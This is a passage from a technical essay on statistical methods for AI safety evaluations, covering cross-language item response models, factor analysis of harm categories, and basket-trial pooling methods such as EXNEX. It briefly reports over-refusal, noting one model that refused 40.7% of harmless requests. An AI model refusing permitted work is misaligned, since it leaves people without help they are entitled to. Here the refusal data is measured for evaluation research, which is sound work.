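An AUC of 0.875 for an unseen language means that models' abilities and prompts' difficulties carry over well. The τ terms added nothing there, because estimating a language's τ requires data from that language.

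The simple averages were a weak baseline for comparison. For a new language, the best one available was each model's overall rate, which ignores the prompt. None of the simple methods used a prompt's average in the other nine languages, which an evaluator would naturally try. The result supports sharing prompt difficulties between languages, but it doesn't show that this requires an item response model.

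The AUC also measures only whether the responses are in the right order. Adding the same difficulty to every prompt in the new language would hardly change that order, so a prediction could have an AUC of 0.875 and still be wrong by 20 points about the overall safety rate. Data from other languages can help predict which responses will be unsafe, but this test doesn't show that it can help predict how many.

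The best predictor of whether a new model family would handle a prompt safely was how often the other families had handled the same prompt safely in the same language. Someone evaluating a new model can therefore use other models' results in place of much of the information they lack about the prompts.

### Translated mathematics and knowledge tests

Dhar and colleagues studied right and wrong answers rather than safety. On average across languages, 48.3% of the 187 tested mathematics items showed significant differential item functioning (DIF). That is about 90 items, or 36% of the whole test if none of the anchor items shifted. The share ranged from 34% to 63% across languages, with Swahili and Telugu highest. On Global MMLU, the translated knowledge test, it was 21% in Spanish and 69% in Swahili.

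These figures make it hard to recommend one policy for all languages. An evaluator can reuse most English item difficulties in Spanish, at least on a knowledge test, but reusing them in Swahili would be wrong for most items.

Dhar and colleagues say that scientific subjects are more stable across languages than others. The order of item difficulty supports this, with an average correlation between languages of 0.59 in scientific subjects and 0.49 in the rest. But in their DIF results, 45% of science and mathematics items had shifted, more than in any other subject area, compared with 24% in the humanities. Items can keep roughly the same order even when the difficulty of many has measurably shifted, so which result matters depends on whether the evaluator wants to rank items or predict scores.

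Discrimination is much less stable than difficulty, with a correlation of about 0.10 between languages. Noise doesn't explain this low correlation, because estimates from two separate halves of the models correlated at 0.61 within a language. Correcting for noise would raise the correlation between languages only to about 0.14. Dhar and colleagues couldn't run a DIF test on discrimination because they had no stable items to use as anchors.

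Borrowing discrimination estimates from another language can make model rankings less accurate. Dhar and colleagues selected the most informative half of the items in one language and used it to rank models in another. For models left out of the fitting, items selected with the Rasch model gave a ranking on Global MMLU that correlated at 0.88 with the ranking from the full test. Selecting items with a model that includes discrimination lowered the correlation to 0.78. On the mathematics test, both methods gave a correlation of about 0.95. Choosing items by their average accuracy worked as well as the Rasch model on both tests, so the benefit comes from not borrowing discrimination estimates rather than from using a particular model.

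In *Extending Item Response Theory for Efficient and Meaningful Multilingual Evaluation*, Lior, Frostig and colleagues (2026) present Multilingual-IRT, which splits discrimination into a part for an item's content and a part for its language. It also lets each item's difficulty and each model's ability in a given language differ from their general values. They fitted it to responses from 25 models on a knowledge test in 29 languages and used it to predict responses they had held back.

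The measure was cross-entropy, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. Multilingual-IRT lowered it by 11% to 16% compared with the best method based on average accuracy. If the cross-entropy had been 0.50, for example, it would fall to between 0.42 and 0.45, raising the typical probability of the actual outcome from 61% to about 65%. The gain is modest but useful, and the baseline is of a stronger kind than the one available for an unseen language in the safety study.

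Multilingual-IRT also flagged possible translation errors in all 28 languages other than English, while accuracy-based methods found them mainly in a few. An even spread is plausible, but it doesn't prove the flags are correct, and speakers of each language would still have to check the flagged items.

### What languages can share

Item difficulty is the best candidate for sharing across languages. Suppose the 20 prompts in the eighth language are translations of 20 of the 200 English prompts, and earlier models' results in English show that these 20 are harder than the rest, hard enough to lower the developer's expected score from 90% to 80%. If difficulty carried over perfectly, the probability of 12 or fewer safe responses out of 20 would be 3%, rather than the 0.04% calculated for a rate of 90%. Much of the apparent language gap could then come from an unlucky selection of prompts.

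Difficulty doesn't carry over perfectly between languages, though. With a correlation of 0.5, as on the mathematics test, only about half of the extra difficulty would carry over on average. The expected score would then be 86%, and the probability of 12 or fewer safe responses would be 0.4%. If the developer averaged difficulties over seven languages, about seven-eighths would carry over, because the parts specific to each language would partly cancel, assuming those parts are independent. This is a good reason to use all the available languages rather than English alone.

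A model's overall ability also carries over, as the predictions for unseen languages show, but estimating its δ requires evidence from that model. Grok and GPT models differ too much to predict one's language gap reliably from the other's. Estimating the general difficulty γ requires evidence from the language and test in question. Features of a language can help predict γ, as Uppadhyay and colleagues found for understanding and reasoning scores, but the prediction should have a wide margin. For τ, a value near zero is a sensible starting point unless the same prompt has already shifted in several other languages. An evaluator with little data should not borrow estimates of discrimination.

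The developer can also give the 20 prompts in the eighth language to a few other models. If those models handle 17 or 18 safely, the problem is probably in the developer's own model. If they also handle only about 12 safely, either the translation is faulty or the models share a weakness, and a speaker of the language will have to read the prompts to find out which.

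## Whether policy areas measure one disposition or several

An evaluator can compare languages item by item using translations of the same prompt, but can't compare policy areas this way because a prompt about theft has no equivalent about self-harm. The evaluator can check whether the models that are safest in one area are also the safest in others. If they are, a single disposition to refuse harmful requests may explain most of the results, and the estimate for an area with few prompts can rely heavily on results from the other areas.

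### How factor analysis counts dimensions

Suppose a table has a row for each model, a column for each policy area, and the share of safe responses in each cell. We can correlate every pair of columns across the models. We can then use factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying variables, called factors or dimensions, that would produce these correlations.

The eigenvalues of the correlation matrix help show how many dimensions there are. The first is the variance along the combination of columns on which models differ most. The second is the variance along the combination on which they differ most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. For k columns, the eigenvalues add up to k. If every pair of columns has the same positive correlation r, the first eigenvalue is 1 + (k − 1)r and the others are all 1 − r.

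Here are three invented cases with four areas:

| Correlations between areas | Eigenvalues | First divided by second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every pair | 2.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 5 |
| Two pairs of areas: 0.8 within a pair, 0 between pairs | 1.8, 1.8, 0.2, 0.2 | 1 |
| Two pairs of areas: 0.8 within a pair, 0.5 between pairs | 2.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 | 3.5 |

Zhang and colleagues use a textbook rule that treats data as one-dimensional if the ratio exceeds 3. The last case passes this rule, although two dimensions correlated at 0.63 could have produced it. A high ratio shows that one dimension dominates, but there may be others.

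The ratio also depends on the number of policy areas. If every pair correlates at 0.3, the ratio is 2.7 for four areas and 8.7 for 18, so it doesn't measure how well one area predicts another.

If the columns are single items, differences in difficulty can look like extra dimensions. Suppose 90% of models pass one item, 10% pass another, and every model that passes the harder one also passes the easier one. A single ability explains these results fully, but the items correlate at only 0.11. Item response models deal with this by estimating each item's difficulty along with the dimensions.

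### The evidence for one dimension

Zhang and colleagues took most of their results from MultiJail, a dataset of 315 prompts covering 18 categories of harm. The ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second was 7.37, so they fitted one model to all the categories. They also report a very high Kaiser–Meyer–Olkin value of 0.942. But this statistic measures whether columns share enough variation to make factor analysis worthwhile, and data with several factors can also produce a high value.

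The errors left over after fitting the response formula provide better evidence. Their average correlation was 0.027 for prompts in the same category and 0.004 for prompts in different categories, both far below the usual warning level of 0.2. So if we already know how safe a model is overall, knowing that it failed one weapons prompt barely helps us predict whether it will fail another.

However, small correlations matter more for a category's average, because the errors specific to single prompts partly cancel. With 17 prompts per category, a correlation of 0.027 means that about a third of the leftover variation in the average is shared across the category. This may help explain why models disagreed about which categories were hardest. The average rank correlation between two configurations, calculated from Zhang and colleagues' agreement statistic, was 0.46. The middle half of the rankings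 all placed requests for personal information as the easiest category, but spanned 10 places for bullying and harassment. Some of this disagreement is noise, since most categories had similar safe rates, between 87% and 95%.

The choice of models could also have raised the ratio. Eight of the 61 configurations were Grok models that don't reason before answering, and they were much less safe than the rest. Suppose unsafe rates in two areas were unrelated among these eight and among the other 53, with a standard deviation of 2 points in each group, but the eight were 20 points worse in both areas. The correlation across all 61 would then be 0.92, entirely because of the gap between the two groups.

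Zhang and colleagues conclude that models refuse different harms through a shared mechanism instead of separate "safety circuits". They cite research on models' internals that found a single direction controls refusal. That research is relevant, but the correlations add little to it, because a developer that trains carefully on all 18 categories could get low unsafe rates in each even if the model used 18 separate mechanisms.

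On XSafety, the ratio was 3.31, which Zhang and colleagues call borderline. But they collected one response per prompt there, compared with ten on MultiJail. In their simulation with a single known dimension, the first component explained 24% of the variance with one response per prompt and 73% with ten. The lower ratio on XSafety may therefore come partly from noise.

### The HarmBench audit

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*. They used results from HELM Safety, a public Stanford leaderboard that combines five safety datasets, four of which might measure a tendency to refuse harmful requests. Almost every model passed almost every item on three of those four, so only the results from HarmBench, where the average pass rate was 67%, varied enough to analyze.

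The analysis covered 81 models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. It used 398 HarmBench items: 199 standard items, which make direct harmful requests; 99 contextual items, which put the request in a longer scenario; and 100 items that ask for copyrighted text. Two language models graded each response, and Stewart and colleagues counted it as a pass only if both gave a perfect score.

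They first compared the eigenvalues with those from random tables of the same size and pass rates. Several were larger than chance would produce, but they treated this as a screening result. For the main test, they fitted item response models to 80% of the responses and predicted the rest, repeating this for five random splits. The table shows the log-loss (the same measure as the cross-entropy in Lior and colleagues' multilingual study) and the typical probability it implies for the actual outcome.

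| Model | Dimensions | Log-loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasch | 1 | 0.330 | 72% |
| With discrimination | 1 | 0.470 | 63% |
| With discrimination and a floor for each item | 1 | 0.322 | 72% |
| Exploratory (any item can depend on any dimension) | 2 | 0.287 | 75% |
| Standard, contextual and copyright | 3 | 0.258 | 77% |
| HarmBench's seven harm topics | 7 | 0.255 | 77% |

Exploratory models with three to ten dimensions did no better than about 0.28. Stewart and colleagues prefer the three-factor model because it has fewer parameters than the seven-factor one and predicts almost as well.

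The 0.470 is suspicious because the Rasch model is a special case of the model with discrimination, so the larger model should fit the training data at least as well. Its reported fit was much worse, which suggests that the estimation went wrong. The comparison with 0.322 is fairer, and Stewart and colleagues use it as their main benchmark. The three-factor model had a lower log-loss than this benchmark on all five splits, by 0.064 on average. Even when every item had the same discrimination, using three factors instead of one lowered the log-loss from 0.330 to 0.263. The evidence against a single dimension for the whole of HarmBench is therefore fairly strong.

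Copyright accounts for much of the difference. The standard and contextual factors correlated at 0.785, but copyright correlated with them at only 0.451 and 0.603, respectively. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorized it during training. A model that can't recall a song's lyrics may pass even if it has no disposition to refuse. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't measure memorization to test it.

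In a repeat of the analysis without the copyright items, separate factors for standard and contextual items still predicted better on every split. But the log-loss fell only from 0.293 to 0.278, which raises the typical probability assigned to the observed outcome from about 75% to 76%. The form of a request seems to matter a little beyond its difficulty, but this is weak evidence for two separate dispositions.

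Stewart and colleagues also tested for DIF between developers, comparing 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models of similar estimated ability. When they matched models on a single score for all of HarmBench, 13 items were harder for one developer's models than for the other's. When they used separate scores for standard, contextual and copyright items, only one such item remained. A second dimension can produce this pattern. If one developer's models are unusually good at copyright, for example, copyright items will look too easy for them when models are matched on the overall score. But the separate scores come from the same items being tested, so they may also hide real differences between developers.

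The audit has other limits. It has far fewer models than items, and models from one developer share training methods. The graders may be biased, and Stewart and colleagues didn't repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original scoring system. The choice of grader could matter especially for copyright, where a language model may not be able to tell whether a text is a faithful copy.

### How far the studies disagree

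| | MultiJail | XSafety | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 315 in each of ten languages | 3,080 across ten languages | 398 |
| Models | 61 configurations of 16 models | 53 configurations | 81 models |
| Responses or grades | Ten responses per prompt | One response per prompt | One combined grade per prompt |
| Test | Ratio of eigenvalues above 3 | Ratio of eigenvalues above 3 | Prediction of held-out responses |
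| Result | 7.37 | 3.31 | One dimension predicts worse than several |

The different tests may explain much of the disagreement. If we assume that the items in each group measure their factor equally well, we can estimate HarmBench's eigenvalue ratio at roughly 4 from the correlations between its three factors. HarmBench would therefore probably pass Zhang and colleagues' rule, even though it fails the stricter test of prediction.

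The items also differ in that MultiJail has no copyright category, and HarmBench comes much closer to a single dimension when its copyright items are removed. The two studies are therefore compatible for ordinary harmful requests. One disposition explains much of the difference between models, while smaller differences between policy areas remain.

Those smaller differences can still matter. In the seven-factor model, the correlations between topics other than copyright were mostly between 0.65 and 0.85. A correlation of 0.65 leaves 76% of the standard deviation between models in one area unexplained by the other, and 0.85 still leaves 53%. We can't tell from these studies how much of the rest comes from the choice of models, because nobody has run the same tests on both datasets with the same models.

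### From many models to one model

A shared dimension does not fully justify pooling policy areas, because it describes how models differ from one another, while an evaluator usually wants to know about one model. The common pattern is useful evidence about a new model only if that model follows it, and a model can depart from it without changing the correlations much.

Suppose scores in two areas correlate at 0.95 across 60 models, with a standard deviation of 10 points in each area. We then add a model that is average in one area but 30 points below average in the other. The correlation falls only to 0.89, so factor analysis would still support a single dimension. But estimating the new model's score in its weak area from its score in the other would give a result about 30 points too high.

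Models differ in how much their safety depends on the type of harm. In *Safety for Whom?*, Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026) tested assistants that see through a user's smart glasses, using a benchmark of 2,902 harmful queries, each with a short video. For each of six types of harm, they compared a model's rate of unsafe responses with its overall rate.

Gemini 3 Flash's overall rate was 57.7%, but its rate was 28.2 points lower for physical harm and 17.2 points higher for psychological harm. Some types have to be above a model's average and others below it, so the size of the gap is more informative than the opposite signs. The gap between physical and psychological harm was 45 points for Gemini, but only about 18 for MiniCPM-o 4.5, an open-source model with an overall rate of 77.3%. Gemini's gap was still about twice as large when measured in logits, so the percentage scale doesn't explain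 the difference. For sexual and societal harm, the deviations were smaller, and their direction differed between models.

The psychological queries may be milder than the physical ones. One example asks for a caption that would get the user mocked, and many people wouldn't expect an assistant to refuse it. But all the models received the same queries, so this doesn't explain why the gap was so much larger for Gemini.

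A developer who assumed that Gemini followed MiniCPM's pattern could make a large error. Suppose the developer tests Gemini with 20 psychological queries and 15 of the responses are unsafe, a rate of 75%. Assuming a spread of 7 points between types of harm, which is close to MiniCPM's, gives a shrinkage weight of 0.34. Pooling towards Gemini's overall rate would then lower the estimate to 64%, about 11 points too low.

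A model can also fail in different areas for different reasons. In a separate test, Han and colleagues asked models to identify what the user wanted to do and who might be harmed. Gemini was correct on 86% of privacy queries but 58% of psychological ones, although its unsafe rate was above average for both. Teaching Gemini to recognize harm might help with psychological queries, but it would probably help less with privacy queries, where Gemini usually recognizes the harm and often assists anyway.

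An evaluator who uses results from other areas to estimate a model's safety in one area should check whether the model fits the pattern seen in earlier models. Suppose earlier models' results predict that a new model will respond safely to 92% of the prompts in an area, but it responds safely to only 31 out of 40. If the prediction were right, a result that low would have a probability of about 0.4%. With 16 independent areas, the chance of at least one such result would be about 6%. The low result would be a reason to write more prompts in that area and, in the meantime, to stop adjusting the area's estimate towards the prediction.

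New models are especially likely to need this check, because a change in training can affect only a few areas. Correlations between areas in earlier models would not have shown which two policy areas lowered Claude Opus 5's overall rate the most.

### What correlated areas can share

If areas are correlated but not interchangeable, an evaluator can use a model's results in well-tested areas to predict its result in a thinly tested one. The prediction should be based on how the areas were related in other models, because a plain average assumes that all areas are equally difficult. σ² is then the variance that the prediction leaves unexplained, as with predictions from language features.

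Suppose models differ by 10 points in each area, and the thin area has 50 items and a true rate near 80%. If the correlation is 0.785, as between standard and contextual requests, the unexplained spread is 6.2 points and the shrinkage weight on the area's own data is 0.55. If the correlation is 0.603, the higher of the two for copyright, the unexplained spread is 8.0 points and the weight is 0.67. In both cases the estimate for the thin area uses some information from outside it, and a lower correlation automatically reduces how much.

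Policy areas share less information about how prompts change between languages. Zhang and colleagues found that language and harm category together explained only 8.2% of the variation in τ. They also found that the highest values clustered in physical harms. Among the 100 highest, theft ranked first with an average of 4.02, but at least eight of its 18 values came from one prompt about hot-wiring a car. Without those eight, theft averages about 2.1, close to discrimination. An evaluator with few theft prompts in Swahili therefore has little reason to assume that theft needs its own language adjustment.

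Which areas belong in a composite score depends on what the score is meant to show. If it estimates how often users receive unsafe responses, the evaluator can weight areas by how often users ask about them, however many dimensions the areas measure. If it is meant to show how strongly a model tends to refuse harmful requests, copyright should have a separate score. A model that passes 40% of HarmBench's copyright items and 80% of its other items gets about 70% overall. A model that passes 70% of both gets the same score, although it is more likely to help with harmful requests that don't involve copyright.

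Refusals of harmless requests also need a separate score. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models and found a correlation of −0.03 between the rates of refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.40, so their claim that one rate reveals essentially nothing about the other is too strong. But individual models show why the two rates shouldn't be merged. On one benchmark, Airavata, a model built for Indian languages, refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B had rates below 1% for both.

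A policy area that nearly every model passes adds almost the same amount to every model's composite score, which makes the remaining differences look smaller. Removing the area from a score used to rank models would make those differences easier to see. The developer should still test the area and report the results, because the next model may fail it.

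## Statistical models that decide how much to pool

Ordinary partial pooling uses one spread σ for every slice, so it treats a slice with a real weakness the same way as a slice with an unlucky sample. Cancer researchers face the same problem in basket trials and have developed models that infer how much each group's estimate should draw on data from the others.

A basket trial tests one drug in several groups of patients, called baskets, who have different cancers but the same genetic mutation. *How to Add Baskets to an Ongoing Basket Trial with Information Borrowing* (Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of the drug vemurafenib that enrolled 122 patients and planned for 13 per basket. Three baskets closed because they recruited too few patients, and the investigators moved their patients into an "all other" group.

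The shared mutation is a reason to expect similar results in every basket, but often only some of the cancers respond. Partial pooling can then make the drug look effective in cancers where it does nothing (Jin, Riviere and colleagues, 2020, *Bayesian Methods for the Analysis of Early-Phase Oncology Basket Trials*).

Evaluation slices fit this description closely. The model under test corresponds to the drug, each language to a type of cancer, and each safe response to a patient who improves. The main difference is that an evaluator can usually write more prompts, while a hospital can't find more patients with a rare cancer.

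One early design tests whether all baskets have the same response rate, and borrows information between them only if the test doesn't reject equal rates. Jin and colleagues object that a rejection doesn't mean every basket is different. In the eight-language example, with 12 safe responses out of 20 in the eighth language, a chi-squared test rejects equal rates (p is about 0.008), so the developer would estimate all eight languages separately, although seven of them have identical scores.

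### The exchangeable–nonexchangeable mixture

In 2016 Beat Neuenschwander and colleagues proposed a model, known as EXNEX, that makes this decision for each slice. It works as follows:

1. Give each slice a prior probability of being exchangeable with the others.
2. Describe the exchangeable slices by a bell curve with a common centre and spread.
3. Describe a slice that stands apart by a wide bell curve of its own, chosen beforehand.
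4. Compare how well the two curves predict the slice's result, and update the probability.
5. Estimate the slice's true score under each curve, and average the two estimates using the updated probabilities.

Software works on the logit scale and performs these steps together, because the common centre and spread depend on which slices belong to the group. We can do the arithmetic by hand if we use percentages and fix both curves. Suppose the exchangeable curve is centred on 90% with a spread of 4 points, the separate curve is centred on 50% with a spread of 30 points, and the eighth language is equally likely to belong to either.

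Under each curve, an observed score has variance spread² + d, where spread is the curve's standard deviation and d is the sampling variance. For 12 safe responses out of 20, d is 0.012. The exchangeable curve predicts a score of 90% with a standard deviation of √(0.0016 + 0.012), or 11.7 points, so the observed 60% is 2.6 standard deviations below the prediction. The separate curve predicts 50% with a standard deviation of 31.9 points, so 60% is only 0.3 standard deviations above the prediction. At 60%, the separate curve has a height of 1.19 and the exchangeable curve 0.125, a ratio of 9.5. With equal prior odds, the probability that the separate curve is the right one for this language is 9.5/10.5, or about 90%.

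If the language is exchangeable, partial pooling gives 86.5%, as before. If it stands apart, the same formula with the separate curve gives 58.8%. The average is

0.905 × 58.8% + 0.095 × 86.5% = 61%

The table repeats the calculation for other results.

| Safe responses out of 20 | Ordinary partial pooling | Probability of standing apart | EXNEX estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 86% | 90% | 61% |
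| 14 | 87% | 60% | 76% |
| 16 | 88% | 25% | 86% |
| 18 | 90% | 10% | 90% |

The EXNEX estimate stays close to 90% when a language's raw score differs slightly from 90%, and moves most of the way to the raw score when the difference is large. That is what a developer looking for an unusual language would want, but the estimate is unstable for differences in between. Going from 14 safe responses to 12 lowers the raw score by 10 points and the EXNEX estimate by 14.

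The average can also be misleading by itself. With 16 safe responses, the estimate of 86% is a weighted average of 88% if the language is exchangeable and 78% if it isn't. A developer who publishes the estimate should also publish the probability that the language is exchangeable.

The bell curves are only an approximation with 20 prompts. Another version works with the counts directly, using beta distributions with the same centres and spreads. In this version, the case with 12 safe responses is still clear, with a 95% probability of standing apart and an estimate of 60%. The case with 16 is still ambiguous, with a probability of 34% and an estimate of 84%.

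### Settings that decide the ambiguous case

Sixteen safe responses provide little evidence about whether the language differs from the others, so the answer depends heavily on the assumptions. The table shows results for that case under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Probability of standing apart | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 25% | 86% |
| Prior probability of standing apart 10% | 4% | 88% |
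| Prior probability of standing apart 90% | 75% | 80% |
| Exchangeable spread 2 points | 25% | 87% |
| Exchangeable spread 8 points | 26% | 84% |
| Separate spread 15 points | 18% | 85% |
| Separate curve centred on 75%, spread 15 points | 48% | 84% |

The prior probability that a language stands apart matters most, and it can change even the clear case. A 10% prior lowers the probability that a language with 12 safe responses stands apart from 90% to 51%, and raises the estimate from 61% to 72%. Daniells and colleagues report the usual advice to set the prior at 50% when little is known. With eight languages, this isn't neutral, because it means expecting four of them to stand apart. A developer who has evaluated earlier models could instead use the share of languages that stood apart in those evaluations.

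Making the separate curve vaguer doesn't make it more neutral, so it needs to be chosen with care. Neuenschwander and colleagues suggest guessing a plausible rate ρ, centring the curve on its logit and setting the variance to 1/ρ + 1/(1 − ρ). This is the sampling variance of a logit from a single observation, so the curve carries about as much information as one prompt. For ρ = 50%, the centre is 0 and the spread is 2 logits. If we redo the example on the logit scale with this curve, 12 safe responses give a 94% probability of standing apart.

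If we raise the spread from 2 logits to 100, the probability falls to 25%. A curve that wide puts nearly all its probability on rates indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, so it gives very little to an ordinary result like 60%. The exchangeable curve also gives 60% a low probability, but a higher one than the wide curve does, so it is favored.

### Letting a few slices deviate

The horseshoe, which Wolbers and colleagues tested on clinical subgroups, models how far each slice deviates from the common mean without explicitly classifying slices as part of the group or separate from it. The deviation of slice i is drawn from a bell curve with spread g × λᵢ, where g is the same for all slices and λᵢ is specific to slice i. The multipliers λᵢ follow a half-Cauchy distribution, which puts half of them below 1 but about 6% above 10, so most deviations are small and a few can be very large.

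The weight on a slice's own data is g²λᵢ²/(g²λᵢ² + d). When g² equals d, the prior density of this weight is highest near 0 and 1 and lowest in the middle, and this U shape gives the method its name. The table compares the three methods on the eighth language, with the common mean at 90% and both σ and g at 4 points.

| Result in the eighth language | Ordinary partial pooling | Horseshoe | EXNEX |
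|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 safe | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| 12 of 20 safe | 86% | 74% | 61% |
| 120 of 200 safe | 73% | 61% | 60% |

With 20 prompts, the horseshoe raises the low score more than EXNEX does. With 200, both methods leave it almost unchanged, while ordinary partial pooling still adds 13 points. The choice between horseshoe and EXNEX therefore matters mainly for slices with few prompts. EXNEX has the practical advantage that its probability of standing apart is easy to explain and to question.

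### Pairs and clusters

EXNEX allows only one exchangeable group. If three languages share a weakness, it may classify all three as non-exchangeable and estimate each one without data from the other two. Multisource exchangeability models solve this by comparing every pair of slices.

*Analyzing Basket Trials under Multisource Exchangeability Assumptions* (Kane, Chen and colleagues, 2019) presents software for such a model. The model assigns each pair of baskets a prior probability, 50% by default, of having the same response rate. The software computes how well each arrangement of matching and non-matching pairs predicts the results, then averages each basket's estimates over the arrangements. Six baskets have 32,768 possible arrangements and eight have about 268 million, so Kane and colleagues recommend exact calculation only for fewer than seven baskets and random sampling of arrangements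 for seven or more.

They applied it to six baskets from the vemurafenib trial:

| Cancer | Patients who responded | Probability of matching lung cancer | Probability of matching colorectal cancer (vemurafenib alone) | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 8 of 19 | | 0.2% | 40% |
| Two rare histiocytic diseases | 6 of 14 | 94% | 0.2% | 39% |
| Anaplastic thyroid | 2 of 7 | 87% | 7% | 36% |
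| Bile duct | 1 of 8 | 23% | 64% | 15% |
| Colorectal, vemurafenib alone | 0 of 10 | 0.2% | | 5% |
| Colorectal, with a second drug | 1 of 26 | 0% | 92% | 5% |

The thyroid estimate rose from 29% to 36% because the model borrowed mostly from the two groups with high response rates. The estimate was as precise as one from about 24 patients, although the basket had only seven. Ordinary partial pooling would have moved the thyroid and colorectal estimates towards a common mean that described neither group.

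The software also sorts baskets into clusters. It put bile duct cancer with the colorectal baskets, even though bile duct cancer had a 54% probability of matching thyroid cancer. A developer who saw only the clusters would not know how uncertain that placement was.

These probabilities also show that the model allows contradictory arrangements, in which one rate equals two others that differ from each other. Bile duct cancer matched colorectal cancer with probability 64% and thyroid cancer with probability 54%, so it must have matched both with probability at least 18%. But colorectal and thyroid cancer matched each other with probability only 7%, so the model gives contradictory arrangements a probability of at least 11%.

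Bayesian model averaging avoids this by including only consistent clusters. There are five ways to divide three slices into clusters, and 4,140 ways to divide eight. *Systematic comparison of Bayesian basket trial designs with unequal sample sizes* (Schmitt and Baumann, 2024) describes a version that gives every slice in a cluster the same rate and weights each division by how well it predicts the data.

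Both methods use "exchangeable" or "clustered" to mean that slices have identical rates. This is a much stronger claim than exchangeability in the usual sense, which allows slices to have different true scores. In the eight-language example, suppose the first seven languages share one rate and the eighth has a 50% prior probability of sharing it. With the software's default prior for a separate rate, the probability that the eighth differs is about 99% if it has 12 safe responses and 30% if it has 16. With thousands of prompts per language, even a real difference of two points would make the model treat two languages as different. This does little harm, because languages with that many prompts hardly need to borrow information from others.

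Other methods, including Zheng and Wason's method and Jin and colleagues' correlated model, gradually reduce borrowing between baskets as their estimated distributions get further apart. In Jin and colleagues' simulations, when at least three of six cancers responded to the drug, all the borrowing methods detected responses much more often than separate analysis did. The correlated model could also produce substantially fewer false positives.

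### Sharing a curve's shape but not its level

Sometimes the slices have different levels but respond in the same way to something else, such as the dose of a drug. Cao, Zheng and Mozgunov (2026), in *A Bayesian Phase I/II basket design with robust information borrowing*, model the probability of a toxic reaction in basket k as

logit(probability) = αₖ + exp(βₖ) × log(dose / reference dose)

Here αₖ sets the risk at the reference dose and βₖ sets how quickly the risk rises. The model lets each basket share both values with other baskets, share only βₖ, or share neither. It treats the drug's benefit similarly, with a curve that can rise, level off or fall.

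In an evaluation, task difficulty could take the place of the dose. Suppose that in most languages a model responds safely to 95% of direct harmful requests and 80% of jailbreaks, a difference of 1.56 logits. In another language, the developer has tested only jailbreaks, and 10 of 20 responses were safe. If this language has the same difference but its own overall level of safety, the expected rate for direct requests is 83%, with a rough interval of 66% to 92%. Pooling the level too would move this estimate towards 95%, while analysing the language separately would give no estimate for direct requests.

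This kind of sharing suits a difference of degree. If the language changes how much harder jailbreaks are than direct requests, the prediction will be wrong and will look more precise than it is because the difference is shared.

Cao and colleagues tested their design on four baskets, five doses and 70 combinations of best doses. In most combinations, the design chose the best dose more often than separate analysis did. In a few where some baskets needed a low dose and others a high one, it did about the same or worse, probably because borrowing information across baskets moved the recommended doses towards the middle.

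### A comparison with unequal group sizes

Schmitt and Baumann compared seven designs in simulated trials with 100 patients in five baskets. They ran each scenario 10,000 times. They used each design to test whether the true response rate in each basket was higher than the null rate of 15%. They set each design's threshold so that, if the drug worked in none of the baskets, the chance of any false positive was about 5%.

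The results below come from trials with baskets of 10, 10, 25, 25 and 30 patients. The first column of numbers gives the average number of correct decisions out of five, across six patterns of true rates. The second shows how often a design wrongly classified the drug as effective in a basket of 10 when the true rates were 15% in both small baskets and 25%, 35% and 35% in the larger ones. The last shows how often it detected a true rate of 40% in a basket of 10 when the drug worked nowhere else.

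| Design | Correct decisions | False positive in a small basket | Lone effect found in a small basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity weights with a size limit | 4.23 | 17% | 39% |
| Size limit with a different similarity measure | 4.19 | 16% | 28% |
| Similarity weights without a limit | 4.16 | 32% | 39% |
| Ordinary hierarchical model | 4.15 | 18% | 24% |
| EXNEX | 4.15 | 18% | 24% |
| Bayesian model averaging | 4.14 | 22% | 26% |
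| Fujikawa's similarity design | 4.11 | 41% | 27% |

The averages differ by less than 3%, but the error rates in a single small basket differ by a factor of more than two. An evaluator who chose a method from the first column alone would hardly notice the difference in error rates. In a safety evaluation, a false positive would mean declaring a model safe in a language with a small slice, where it is unsafe, because it is safer in the languages with larger slices.

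The size limit prevents a slice from borrowing more information from any one other slice than it has itself. The eighth language, with 20 prompts, could borrow at most 20 prompts' worth from each of the seven languages with 200, but that still allows 140 prompts' worth in total. The estimate would be 86% at full borrowing, and only the similarity weights would keep it below that.

Schmitt and Baumann's own design did best on average, but they tuned the designs on the same simulated data they used to compare them, which favours methods with more settings to tune. The version with a different similarity measure has no settings to tune and did nearly as well, which strengthens the case for a size limit.

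We can learn less about EXNEX from the comparison. Its results nearly match those of the ordinary hierarchical model. Schmitt and Baumann attribute this to similar settings, including a prior probability of 80% to 90% that each basket was exchangeable. They also gave the separate curve a spread of 100 logits. In the eight-language example, that spread and a 90% prior for exchangeability would lower the probability that a language is separate to about 4%, even if 12 of its 20 responses were safe. EXNEX could therefore hardly ever treat a basket as separate, and a narrower curve might have produced quite different results.

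Thresholds also need testing on cases where the drug works in some groups but not others. With true rates of 15%, 15%, 25%, 35% and 35%, the chance of at least one false positive rose from about 5% to 28% for EXNEX and 61% for Fujikawa's design. Daniells and colleagues propose setting thresholds so that the error rate is acceptable on average over several plausible patterns, rather than only when the drug works nowhere.

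They also studied baskets that join a trial late, which resembles adding a language to an established evaluation. When the new basket differed from the old ones, analysing it separately while still borrowing information among the old ones controlled errors better. When it was similar, borrowing detected effects much more often, and no approach was best in every scenario.

### Comparing models on the data

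Developers don't know the true scores, so they must choose a statistical model based on the results they have. HiBayES, a framework the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, fits hierarchical Bayesian models to evaluation results and compares them formally. An evaluator can fit one model with complete pooling, one with separate rates and one with partial pooling, then estimate how well each would predict new data.

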